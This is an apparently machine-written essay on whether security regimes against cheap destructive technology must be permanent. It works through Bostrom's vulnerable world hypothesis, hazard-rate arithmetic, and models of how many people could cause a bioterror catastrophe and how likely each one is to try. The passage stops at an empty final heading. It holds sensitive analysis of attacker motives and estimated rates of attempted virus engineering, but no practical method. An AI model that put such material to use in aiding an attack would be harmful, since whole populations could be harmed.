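# Must protection against cheap destructive technology be permanent? Security regimes and long-run existential risk

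## Background: cheap destruction, security regimes and yearly risk

Cheap destructive technology is technology that would let one person or a small group do damage that today takes the resources of a state. Nuclear weapons do not qualify, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes".

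In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend. Suppose he had also realized that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If he warned President Roosevelt, as he and Albert Einstein later did about real atomic bombs, the government might close the physics departments. The expelled students would then try to guess what the danger was, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would find the method on their own anyway.

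Once the method is public, governments can only try to take away the materials. Metal is too basic to civilization to ban. Governments could ban glass and seize batteries, but broken glass would litter the landscape for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, society survives without ordinary use of glass or electricity and under strict surveillance, with paid informants, frequent police raids on homes, and execution on the spot for anyone who holds banned materials. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

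The police in the optimistic version have no obvious date on which to stop, because any citizen could still build a bomb next year, and so could their grandchildren. A security regime is the set of laws, monitoring, policing and international institutions that keep people from using a technology of this kind. Would such a regime have to last for ever, or only until somebody invented a defence? Its yearly risk matters too, since a permanent regime that fails every few decades would not be worth much. How small a yearly chance of catastrophe could a regime achieve in either case?

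### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's more careful version is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition".

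That phrase is his name for the present world order, which he describes by three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a forbidden act virtually impossible, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. States also have no dependable way to solve coordination problems with one another when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, the world contains a very large number of actors with the usual human spread of motives. Many of them pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

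A world full of police forces can still be "semi-anarchic", because every well-run state forbids murder and still has murders. Societies can survive that gap in enforcement while a murderer can kill only a few people, but not if each murderer could destroy a city.

Bostrom argues for the apocalyptic residual mostly by pointing to how much people's character and circumstances differ. He infers that some fraction of people will do almost anything, whether out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, or more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. He cites no measurements for this rate, but he notes that two organized groups, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

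Bostrom defines a "Type-1" vulnerability as one in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear device in a year of work, that might fall short of a Type-1 vulnerability, since the great majority of cities could well survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year producing a biological agent that kills billions after release at a single point, Bostrom expects that civilization, in its present condition, would probably not last more than a few years. A weapon that ruins only one city per use can also qualify if it is so easy to make that hundreds of people would each use one, even without knowing of one another.

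His typology also covers dangers that do not depend on rare motives: rival states that gain by striking first, billions of people who each benefit from a slightly harmful activity, and an experiment with a hidden flaw. Surveillance of individuals matters most for Type-1 vulnerabilities, so the question of how long it must last arises mainly for them.

Bostrom concludes that completely halting technological development to avoid cheap destructive technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. Changing people's motives would not protect against a weapon that needs only one willing user, unless no willing users remained. The remaining option is to combine policing that can stop people before they act with global governance strong enough to keep any state from opting out, because one country without controls would expose all the others. His extreme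 illustration of such policing is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a monitored camera.

None of this shows that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom regards the matter as open, and says only that the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He does not judge whether more surveillance and stronger global governance would be good overall, and he says almost nothing about their drawbacks. The hypothesis is also easier to accept than it may look, because it sets no date. It would be true whether a black ball emerged in fifty years or in five thousand. But the date matters a great deal to anyone deciding what institutions to build, and so does how long the danger lasts once it arrives.

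### How vulnerabilities open and close

In Bostrom's paper, a vulnerability begins when the destructive technology becomes available, which in "easy nukes" is when someone discovers the easy method. It ends when technology allows people, at reasonable cost, to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when society loses the ability to produce the explosions, which Bostrom calls technological regress. If no protective technology is possible, which he suspects may be the case for nuclear weapons, and no regress occurs, the world "becomes permanently vulnerable".

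Technological regress is a poor way to close a vulnerability. It does so in the pessimistic version of "easy nukes", where society has collapsed so far that nobody can assemble a bomb, but a security regime exists to prevent that outcome. The effect may also be temporary, because the survivors would remember the method and the vulnerability would return once their descendants had relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity. Bostrom adds in a note that finished weapons can outlast the ability to make new ones. In practice, then, closing a vulnerability means finding affordable protection, since a defence that only rich countries could pay for would leave everyone else exposed.

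Bostrom calls a world "stabilized" if it has changed its policing or governance so much that an open vulnerability no longer leads to catastrophe. Stabilizing the world is easy to confuse with closing the vulnerability, because both prevent catastrophe. If researchers close a vulnerability to an engineered disease by developing cheap protection that works for everybody, somebody may still release the disease, but the harm will be bearable. In a world that is only stabilized, the disease would spread as easily as ever. People there survive because the police reach the would-be attacker in time, and the full danger would return if the police were disbanded.

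The world therefore needs a security regime for exactly as long as the vulnerability stays open. Bostrom does not sort regimes by duration, but his definitions imply both a transitional regime, which people need only until the vulnerability closes, and a permanent regime, which they can never end without the risk returning. With some of the technologies he mentions, protection may be much harder to develop than the means of destruction, which would leave a long gap for a transitional regime to cover. With others, destruction may keep the advantage even at "technological maturity", meaning capabilities close to the maximum attainable, so waiting would not help.

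"Permanent" and "transitional" here describe what the technology allows, whatever the government intends. A government might announce a ten-year emergency programme against a vulnerability that will never close, or continue its surveillance long after a good defence has made it unnecessary. People living under the regime may also be unable to tell which kind they have, because in either case they could see an open vulnerability, a working police system and no defence so far.

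Technologies drawn from the urn may also create vulnerabilities that overlap. If a new vulnerability tends to open before the last has closed, the world would always need a security regime, even though each vulnerability may require only a transitional one.

### Devastation and existential catastrophe

Bostrom's argument and the usual calculations about humanity's long-term future use different thresholds for disaster, and confusing them leads to large errors. Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. In a population of eight billion, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths, which as a share of world population is more than double the toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. For comparison with the GDP threshold, he notes that the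 Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Humanity might recover from devastation but, by definition, not from an existential catastrophe. *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad's paper on the value of reducing existential risk, opens with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of all people with a war that kills everybody. Parfit held that extinction would be many times worse. Extinction would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. The war that kills 99% far exceeds Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but it might not be an existential catastrophe.

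Bostrom deliberately chose the lower threshold. He mentions an existential version of his hypothesis but sets it aside, because he wants to know what could justify drastic surveillance and global governance to people who have reasonable objections to them. He presumes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would favour a large increase if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Arguments about the value of the long-term future need the higher threshold, so a probability estimated for one threshold doesn't apply unchanged to the other.

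In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) puts the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have escalated to nuclear war with the Soviet Union at 10 to 50 percent. He warns that treating this as the chance of humanity's end would be a large exaggeration, since it must still be multiplied by the chance that such a war would end humanity or its civilization, which is far from certain. The same applies to engineered pandemics. Converting a yearly probability of devastation into a yearly probability of existential catastrophe requires a second estimate, of how often devastation would lead to existential catastrophe, and there is very little evidence for making it.

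Some outcomes also meet the higher bar but would not count under Bostrom's numbers. Ord counts a future as an existential catastrophe if humanity is permanently locked into a failed world, even if few people die in the process. A security regime could conceivably produce such a future, so any estimate of the total existential risk under a regime has to include the risk from the regime itself.

### The hazard rate

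The natural measure for comparing regimes of different lengths is the hazard rate, written *h*: the probability per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *h* is 1% every year. Humanity then has a 99% chance of surviving the first year and a chance of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of surviving two. Over 100 years the chance of survival is

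0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. Simply adding up a hundred risks of 1% would give certain doom, which is wrong, because the risk in year 80 counts only if humanity has got through the 79 years before it.

The rate need not stay constant. If it is *h*₁ in the first year, *h*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving *T* years is the product

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₜ), with *t* = *T*.

A security regime works by lowering the yearly rates in this product. During a lapse, when the regime is not working, some of these rates rise again, and low rates in later years cannot cancel the increase.

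The same arithmetic gives a rough yearly risk of devastation from an open vulnerability. Bostrom imagines a biological agent that five people could make in a year, and expects that it would probably bring civilization down "within a few years". If that means better than even odds over five years, the yearly rate of devastation is at least 13%. The exact figure deserves no weight because it rests on a reading of a thought experiment, but it suggests how much risk a security regime might have to suppress.

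### The time of perils

Many writers on existential risk expect the hazard rate to follow a particular path: high for the next few centuries, then very low. The name for the dangerous stretch comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, imagined a sequence of events that might unfold on many planets. Life evolves, intelligence emerges, and science gives the intelligent species the power to save and to take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through "the time of perils". Others perish. On Earth, Sagan thought, the critical moment would take up a few centuries, so that an observer dropped onto the planet at a random time would have less than one chance in 10 million of arriving in it. (One ten-millionth of the Earth's past is about 450 years.)

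Parfit held a similar view. In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history" and wrote that whether humanity survives its most dangerous time depends on how wisely people act over the next few centuries (quoted in MacAskill 2020, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*).

Ord's best guess is that humanity faced an existential risk of about one in a hundred during the twentieth century and faces about one in six during this one, though he presents both figures as rough and open to revision. Spread evenly over each century, these are yearly risks of about 0.01% and 0.18%. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 40% chance of lasting five centuries and a 16% chance of lasting ten. Ord concludes that this period of high risk is unlikely to last more than a small number of centuries, since humanity will either bring the risk down to a sustainable level or destroy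 itself. He thinks success is more likely, because human action causes these risks and can also address them.

Given his estimate, the arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that few civilizations would survive a long period of such risk. The time of perils hypothesis is the stronger claim that risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Supporting it requires an explanation of what would lower the risk and keep it low. In Thorstad's models, much of the value of reducing risk today depends on this hypothesis, which he considers poorly supported. He argues that people believe risk is high now because new technologies have unprecedented destructive power, and that future technologies will probably be even more powerful.

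EA Forum's *Time of perils*, an online reference entry, lists Carl Shulman's reasons for the fall in risk. He thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. One reason is that cheap and ubiquitous detection, barriers and sterilization would make civilization immune to biological threats, which would close a vulnerability in the terms used above. Another is that advanced technology makes stable policies possible, such as AI police systems that enforce treaties against war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. That regime would be permanent or very close to it. Sagan's limits on what people may do could also be either temporary or lasting. So someone can fully accept the time of perils hypothesis and still expect the policing to be permanent.

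## How low the yearly risk must be, and for how long

Multiplying one factor for every year is clumsy when the period is a million years long. The usual formula treats time as continuous:

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

S(T) is the chance that humanity survives *T* years, and h(t) is the hazard rate at time *t*. The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period to give the cumulative hazard. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to minus this total gives the chance of survival. The formula agrees with the yearly product because 1 − *h* is very nearly e⁻ʰ when *h* is small, and multiplying powers of *e* means adding their exponents. Cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. Totals of 0.1, 1 and 5 give survival chances of about 90%, 37% and 0.7%.

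The chance of long-run survival depends only on the total hazard over time. A hazard of 0.2% a year for one century lowers that chance as much as 0.002% a year for a hundred centuries.

### Targets for a constant hazard

If the hazard is constant, the cumulative hazard is *h* × *T*, and a 90% chance of survival requires a total of about 0.105. The table divides that total by each of four periods. Its last column compares each result with a starting hazard of 20% per century, or *h*₀ = 0.00223 a year. This illustrative figure is slightly higher than Ord's one in six, and the numerical example in later sections also starts from it.

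| Period | Highest constant hazard for a 90% chance of survival | Yearly odds | Reduction needed from 0.00223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.05 × 10⁻³ a year | 1 in 950 | 2-fold |
| 10,000 years | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ a year | 1 in 95,000 | 210-fold |
| 1 million years | 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ a year | 1 in 9.5 million | 21,000-fold |
| 1 billion years | 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year | 1 in 9.5 billion | 21-million-fold |

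Ord told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the Earth will remain habitable for roughly a billion years. Over periods like that, natural disasters matter too. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. The true risk may be far lower, but if it were at that upper bound, humanity would have a 32% chance of surviving natural risks for a million years.

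The first two rows show how much easier a transitional regime's task could be. Suppose a regime has to last a century, after which the vulnerability closes and the hazard drops to zero. If the regime halves the illustrative hazard, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. Under a permanent regime with the same yearly hazard, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about 1 in 38,000.

No constant hazard above zero is low enough for ever, because *h* × *T* grows without limit. Eubanks (2008) notes in *Survival Strategies* that the chance of surviving indefinitely is exactly zero unless the yearly chance of survival is exactly 1. There is still no deadline by which the end must come. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) found in *Is there a cap on longevity?* that people seem to face a roughly constant risk of death after the age of 109. Although everybody dies, their data give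 no sign of an age that nobody could reach.

A claim that some policy would bring existential risk "near zero" means little unless it specifies a period. A yearly risk of one in a million gives a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million years.

### A floor or a continuing fall

Indefinite survival is possible if the hazard keeps falling fast enough for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. Some share of a population then never suffers the event, and statisticians call this share the "cure fraction", by analogy with patients who recover completely.

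Suppose the hazard starts at *h*₀ and falls exponentially at a rate *k*. The total hazard over all future time is then *h*₀/*k*. With *h*₀ = 0.00223 and *k* = 1% a year (again an illustrative figure), the total is 0.223, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e⁻⁰·²²³, or 80%. Eubanks uses "years at risk" to mean the time at the starting rate that would give the same total hazard, which here is 100 years. If the hazard fell by only 0.1% a year, the years at risk would be 1,000, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would be 11%.

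A hazard that falls for ever can still be fatal if it falls too slowly. One example is a hazard that declines like 1/*t*, halving in the first 100 years and reaching a tenth of its starting value after 900. It begins with the same 1%-a-year decline as the exponential path, but the decline slows, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit. The next table compares these two paths with one that falls exponentially towards a floor of one in 100,000 a year.

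| Path of the hazard, starting from 0.00223 a year | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 1% a year towards a floor of 10⁻⁵ | 72% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| Falls like 1/*t* | 36% | 13% | 3% |
| Falls 1% a year towards zero | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that, in general, a hazard that falls in proportion to 1/*t* raised to some power has a finite total only if the power is greater than 1. In this example, the chance of surviving indefinitely is again 80% with a power of 2, but only 11% with a power of 1.1.

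A 1/*t* hazard belongs to a Pareto distribution, as *the lindy effect* (2012) points out, and such distributions have thick tails. In the example, catastrophe is certain eventually, but the average time until it happens is infinite, because small chances of extremely long survival dominate the average. Someone who cares about the expected length of the future may therefore judge this path very differently from someone who wants a good chance that catastrophe never happens.

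If the yearly hazard stops falling at some floor, the added danger comes late. On the exponential path, 95% of the total hazard falls within the first three centuries. If the decline instead stopped after 500 years, the hazard would stay at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and humanity would last another 67,000 years on average. People living in year 400 could not tell from the record whether the decline would continue or stop.

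A single source of risk that other improvements don't reduce can also put a floor under the yearly risk. Eubanks imagines somebody who keeps data on hard drives, adds one drive every year, and restores any that fail from the survivors. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data have a 29% chance of lasting for ever. But this assumes that the drives fail independently, and if there is any constant chance of an event that destroys them all at once, the chance of lasting for ever is zero. The same reservation applies to space settlement, another of Shulman's reasons in the EA Forum entry on the time of perils. Settlements would protect humanity against a disaster on one planet, but not against something that could reach all of them.

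Some growth models predict that the hazard will keep falling because richer societies will pay more for safety. The arithmetic shows only how far the hazard would have to fall, not whether it will.

### Uncertainty about the hazard

The figures so far treat the path of the hazard as known, and nobody knows it. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to a constant hazard of 0.1% a year and 10% to a hazard of zero. The average hazard is 0.09% a year. Putting that average into the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 8,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which is badly wrong. The right method is to work out survival separately for each possibility and only then take the average:

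0.9 × e⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10004

Expected survival never falls below 10%, however long the period, because there is a 10% chance that nothing ever goes wrong. If the hazard reaches zero only after a dangerous stretch, that 10% must be multiplied by the chance of surviving the stretch. For instance, a 10% credence in the exponential path above would keep expected survival at or above 8%.

Survival is also evidence about which case is true. Someone who starts with these credences and sees 1,000 years pass without catastrophe should raise their credence in the safe case from 10% to 23%, and after 5,000 years to 94%. The hazard they should expect for the following year keeps falling, even though the real hazard is constant in both cases. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) used this effect to explain why people discount future rewards as if they expected the risk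 of losing a reward to fall with delay.

Not every kind of uncertainty about the risk leaves a lasting chance of survival. Suppose someone treats every constant risk per century from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1% for 99 centuries and keeps shrinking towards zero. The lasting 10% in the first example came from a nonzero credence in a world where the cumulative hazard is finite. That credence needs an argument, and it greatly affects the value of reducing risk now. It is also a modest requirement, since anyone who thinks long-term survival has almost no chance must be almost certain that the cumulative hazard will not be finite.

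### Existential security

Ord calls the goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". He considers zero risk impossible and warns that trying to achieve it could backfire. He instead proposes a risk budget for humanity's entire future, which each generation may use only sparingly.

The forum post *what is existential security* quotes his numerical example. If humanity reduced existential risk to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If it cut the risk by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), it would have a 90.46% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. This is the *h*₀/*k* calculation again, with 0.01 divided by 0.1. The post adds that a constant risk would also be enough if it were tiny and the future were finite. A risk of one in 100 trillion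 per year, over the trillion years until some external limit, adds up to about 1%.

Ord thinks that a steady decline may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Better institutions and a better understanding of the risks would go on helping in later centuries, so the same effort each century could keep lowering the risk. Humanity might also reach a technological ceiling, beyond which no new dangers appear. The first argument is weaker in a world where destruction keeps getting cheaper. If every decade more people become able to cause a catastrophe, the police must stop more of them just to keep the risk constant. But the risk has to fall, so safeguards would have to accumulate faster than threats.

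One can also object to this kind of safety. In Ord's strategy, existential security comes first, followed by the "Long Reflection", in which humanity works out at leisure what future it wants, and then by the achievement of its potential. People attracted to that plan were presumably hoping for relief from danger. A world that survives only through constant and perhaps ever-increasing vigilance offers no such relief, even though it could meet Ord's definition of existential security, which concerns only the amount of risk. The objection doesn't show that such a world would be unsafe, but vigilance severe enough to prevent free discussion of humanity's future would defeat the purpose of the Long Reflection. Closing vulnerabilities would give the kind of security people had hoped for, because cheap protection keeps working without constant vigilance.

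### Risks of staying and risks of moving

Whether time helps or harms depends on where the risk comes from. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid impact, comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its total does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry attributes the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

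A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked what would happen if growth stopped for 1,000 years. The commenter understood the post's model to imply that the hazard would stay constant and the total chance of extinction would keep growing. The commenter's intuition, however, was that the hazard would drop to nearly zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies.

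The "easy nukes" scenario shows that halting technological progress can either prevent a danger or lock it in. If progress stopped the year before anyone discovered the easy method, the world would be safe from it, but if it stopped a year after the discovery, anybody could still build a bomb in each of the next thousand years, and nobody would be developing a defence. More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain if existing technology carries any ongoing risk, but that complete stagnation is the safest path if all the risk comes from new technology.

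*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the development of AI, splits cumulative hazard into two integrals along these lines. The first grows with the time spent at each level of capability. The second depends only on how far capability advances, so going slower doesn't change it. This independence from speed is an assumption, though. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow that introducing several technologies at once may be more or less dangerous than introducing them one after another.

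Drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn is a transition, but a cheap weapon that anybody can make leaves behind a state risk, which a security regime has to suppress every year. If the vulnerability closes, the state risk ends, and the cumulative hazard from that weapon is finite. A long series of dangerous inventions could still be fatal, even if every vulnerability eventually closes. If each invention carried a 1% chance of extinction before somebody found a defence, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving 20 of them and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000, whether they arrived over a century or over a million years.

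## Estimating the risk when many people could cause a catastrophe

The risk from a cheap weapon depends on how many people could use it and how likely each is to do so. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2019) models these as *E*, the number of people able to end civilization, and *P*, the probability that each person does so in a given year.

One such person refrains for a year with probability 1 − *P*. If all *E* people act independently, the chance that everybody refrains for *y* years is

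S(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

When *P* is tiny, the yearly hazard is very nearly *E* × *P*. Civilization then has an even chance of ending within about 0.7/(*EP*) years, which is its median lifetime (0.7 is ln 2, rounded).

Sotos calculates that if a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median time until one occurs is about 700 years. For ten thousand people with a one-in-ten-million chance each, he finds that the risk reaches 1% within about ten years. The two cases carry the same risk, although the first figure sounds more reassuring, because *EP*, the number of people times each person's annual chance, is 0.001 in both. Each case therefore has a median of about 700 years and reaches a 1% risk in about a decade.

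Sotos estimated *E* using PubMed, an index of biomedical research. About 180,000 people published five or more papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. The table shows the formula's results for his two examples and for this count.

| People able to end civilization (*E*) | Yearly chance for each (*P*) | Yearly hazard | Median lifetime | Risk in the first century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
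| 1 million | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | 700 years | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | 700 years | 9.5% |
| 180,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.018% | 3,900 years | 1.8% |
| 180,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.8% | 39 years | 83% |

Sotos concludes that the median lifetime is decades to centuries, even with values of *P* he considers optimistic. The last two rows show how much that conclusion depends on *P*, which nobody has measured.

An earlier model, in Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), gives civilizations a mean lifetime of 8,000 years. Cooper argued that any species with computers good enough to build rockets would almost immediately use them to reverse-engineer its own genetics, and that some individual would then design a pathogen that killed everybody. The median lifetime in the table's first row is 700 years. Under a constant hazard *h* the mean is 1/*h*, so that median corresponds to a mean of 1,000 years,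 about an eighth of Cooper's.

Both papers try to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. The difference between 1,000 and 8,000 years hardly matters for that purpose, because both are very short compared with the age of the galaxy. It matters much more to a government deciding whether to watch its citizens, since a constant hazard of one in 8,000 a year is only a 1.2% risk per century.

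Sotos also calculates that after 80 median lifetimes only one civilization in 10²⁴ would be left. That figure comes from halving the number of survivors 80 times, which assumes that the hazard never changes in any civilization. If even one civilization in a million found a lasting defence, about a billion billion times as many would survive. The model is therefore much more useful for the first decades or centuries after a vulnerability opens than for the very long run.

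### Copying, failure, growth and accidents

Real attackers do not act independently, because they belong to the same movements, read the same manifestos and live through the same wars. If these shared influences cluster attacks without making them more common, they lower the hazard. If attacks came in batches of ten, with the same average number per year, years with any attack would be a tenth as common. One successful attack is enough to end civilization, so the other nine would add nothing. But attackers also imitate one another, so a widely reported failed attempt could inspire others, which would raise *P*.

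The model also assumes that everyone who acts succeeds. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) describes how the sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, failed several times to produce biological agents before it gave up and made the nerve gas sarin instead. Police also stop some attackers. If only one serious attempt in ten would succeed, the hazard is a tenth of the rate of attempts.

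*E* and *P* are also unlikely to stay constant. Suppose a million people can cause the catastrophe at first, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so per year, and their number doubles every ten years as the technology spreads. Civilization's median lifetime would then be 56 years, compared with 700 if the number stayed at a million. If defences instead reduced the initial hazard by 1% a year for ever, civilization would have a 90% chance of never suffering the catastrophe, though Sotos doubts that defences would help much.

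Some forecasters expect the danger to rise and then fall. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) draws on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were specialists in the relevant risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions. They estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The specialists' median answers were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. These imply a yearly chance of about 0.36% between 2030 and 2050, but only 0.05% in the following half-century. The superforecasters' answers (0.25%, 1.5% and 4%) imply a nearly flat rate of 0.05% to 0.06% throughout. These yearly rates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, but they suggest that the two groups disagree mainly about the next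 few decades.

*P* should also include accidents. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines 500 people with access to a "doomsday button", each of whom has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that somebody presses it within a decade is 99%. Deterrence and searching for dangerous motives would not help, because none of these people wants to harm anyone. The risk would fall only if there were fewer buttons or the users were more careful.

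### Unequal people and an unknown average

Sotos claims that any spread in *P* lowers the chance of survival. This is true of differences between people if their average stays the same, but the effect is tiny. Suppose a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance, which gives a median lifetime of 693 years. In the most unequal distribution of the same total, one person has a one-in-a-thousand chance and the other 999,999 have none. This shortens the median lifetime by about four months.

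Uncertainty about the average *P* raises expected survival, as uncertainty about the hazard did earlier, and the effect is much larger. Suppose there is a 90% chance that everyone's *P* is one in ten billion and a 10% chance that it is 9.1 in a billion. The expected *P* is still one in a billion. With a million capable people, a *P* known to be one in a billion gives civilization a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. With the uncertain *P*, the chance is 81%, because there is little danger in the more likely case.

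This does not make the near future much safer. Over the first ten years, the risk is about 1% in both versions. People who are unsure of *P* usually start from a middle guess rather than an average. If someone considers one in ten billion, one in a billion and one in a hundred million equally likely, their middle guess is one in a billion, but the risk they face in the first decade is 3.5% instead of the 1% that guess implies. Most of that risk comes from the highest value. The chance of lasting 1,000 years still rises a little, from 37% to 42%.

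The same mathematics undermines the puzzle that led to both models. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) describes work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of very uncertain factors. Multiplying the best estimate of each factor gave a chance of less than one in 10³³ that humanity is alone in the galaxy, but using the full range of uncertainty for each factor raised that chance to about one in three. If they are right, our failure to see other civilizations is not very surprising and gives little reason to believe that civilizations tend to destroy themselves, so the case for a high hazard on Earth has to rest on evidence about people.

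### Evidence on destructive motives

The obvious objection to a high *P* is that hardly anybody wants a global catastrophe. Even most people who kill for a cause don't want one. Torres points out that terrorists usually have goals that require the world to keep existing. If humanity had been annihilated, the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland, and the Islamic State could not have ruled the Middle East. Governments have similar reasons for restraint, since a nuclear war that ruined harvests everywhere would make it harder for North Korea's leaders to hold territory.

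The exceptions Torres lists are apocalyptic believers who think the world must be destroyed to be saved, radical environmentalists who think human extinction is necessary to protect the biosphere, and people such as school shooters who want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Another group is negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimize suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart observed in 1958 that this view seems to imply that humanity should be destroyed, since nobody would then be left to suffer. Most philosophers who discuss the view have no plans to destroy humanity, but if everyone had access to a weapon capable of it, one person who took the conclusion literally would be enough.

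Motives also affect what kind of disaster to expect. Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs to scientists and businesspeople in the United States, wanted industrial civilization to collapse but did not want humanity to die out. Someone like him might try to cause devastation but avoid the weapons most likely to cause extinction.

The forum post *who shapes global risk* describes two longer studies, published in 2018, in which Torres tries to catalogue every kind of person or group that might destroy the world, deliberately or by accident. A catalogue can show that such people exist, but not how common they are among those with the necessary skills.

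The historical record contains few cases. CTC Sentinel (2022), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy, concludes that bioterrorism has been rare and will probably remain so, even after the COVID-19 pandemic showed how much damage a disease can do. This rarity is good evidence against the larger values of *P*, but it can't establish whether *P* is one in a hundred million or one in a billion, a tenfold difference in the hazard. If 180,000 people had all been capable for ten years and none had acted, that would be 1.8 million person-years without an attack. The standard 95% upper bound on *P* would be three divided by that number, or about 1.7 in a million. If *P* were one in a billion, it would take a billion person-years of observation to expect even one attack.

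Data on murder in the general population cover far more person-years, but most murderers have no scientific training, and *P* has to describe people who are already capable of causing a catastrophe. Long training might weed out impulsive and unstable people, or it might give a determined person the idea of causing one.

Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, nonetheless estimates how common the motive is, as part of a model of attacks by individuals and very small groups. He estimates that each year about 0.3 in every million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, compared with 0.03 per million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.01 per million of everybody else. He counts only efforts of at least a month as attempts, and he rates the public evidence for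 these figures as low.

Difficulty protects against attacks because many would-be attackers would give up. Righetti estimates from past plots, surveys, and data on diets and gym memberships that only about 8% of people willing to spend six weeks on an attack would keep going for a year. A technology that shortened the work from a year to six weeks would therefore raise the number of successful attackers more than tenfold, even if nobody's motives changed.

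### Evidence on how many people are capable

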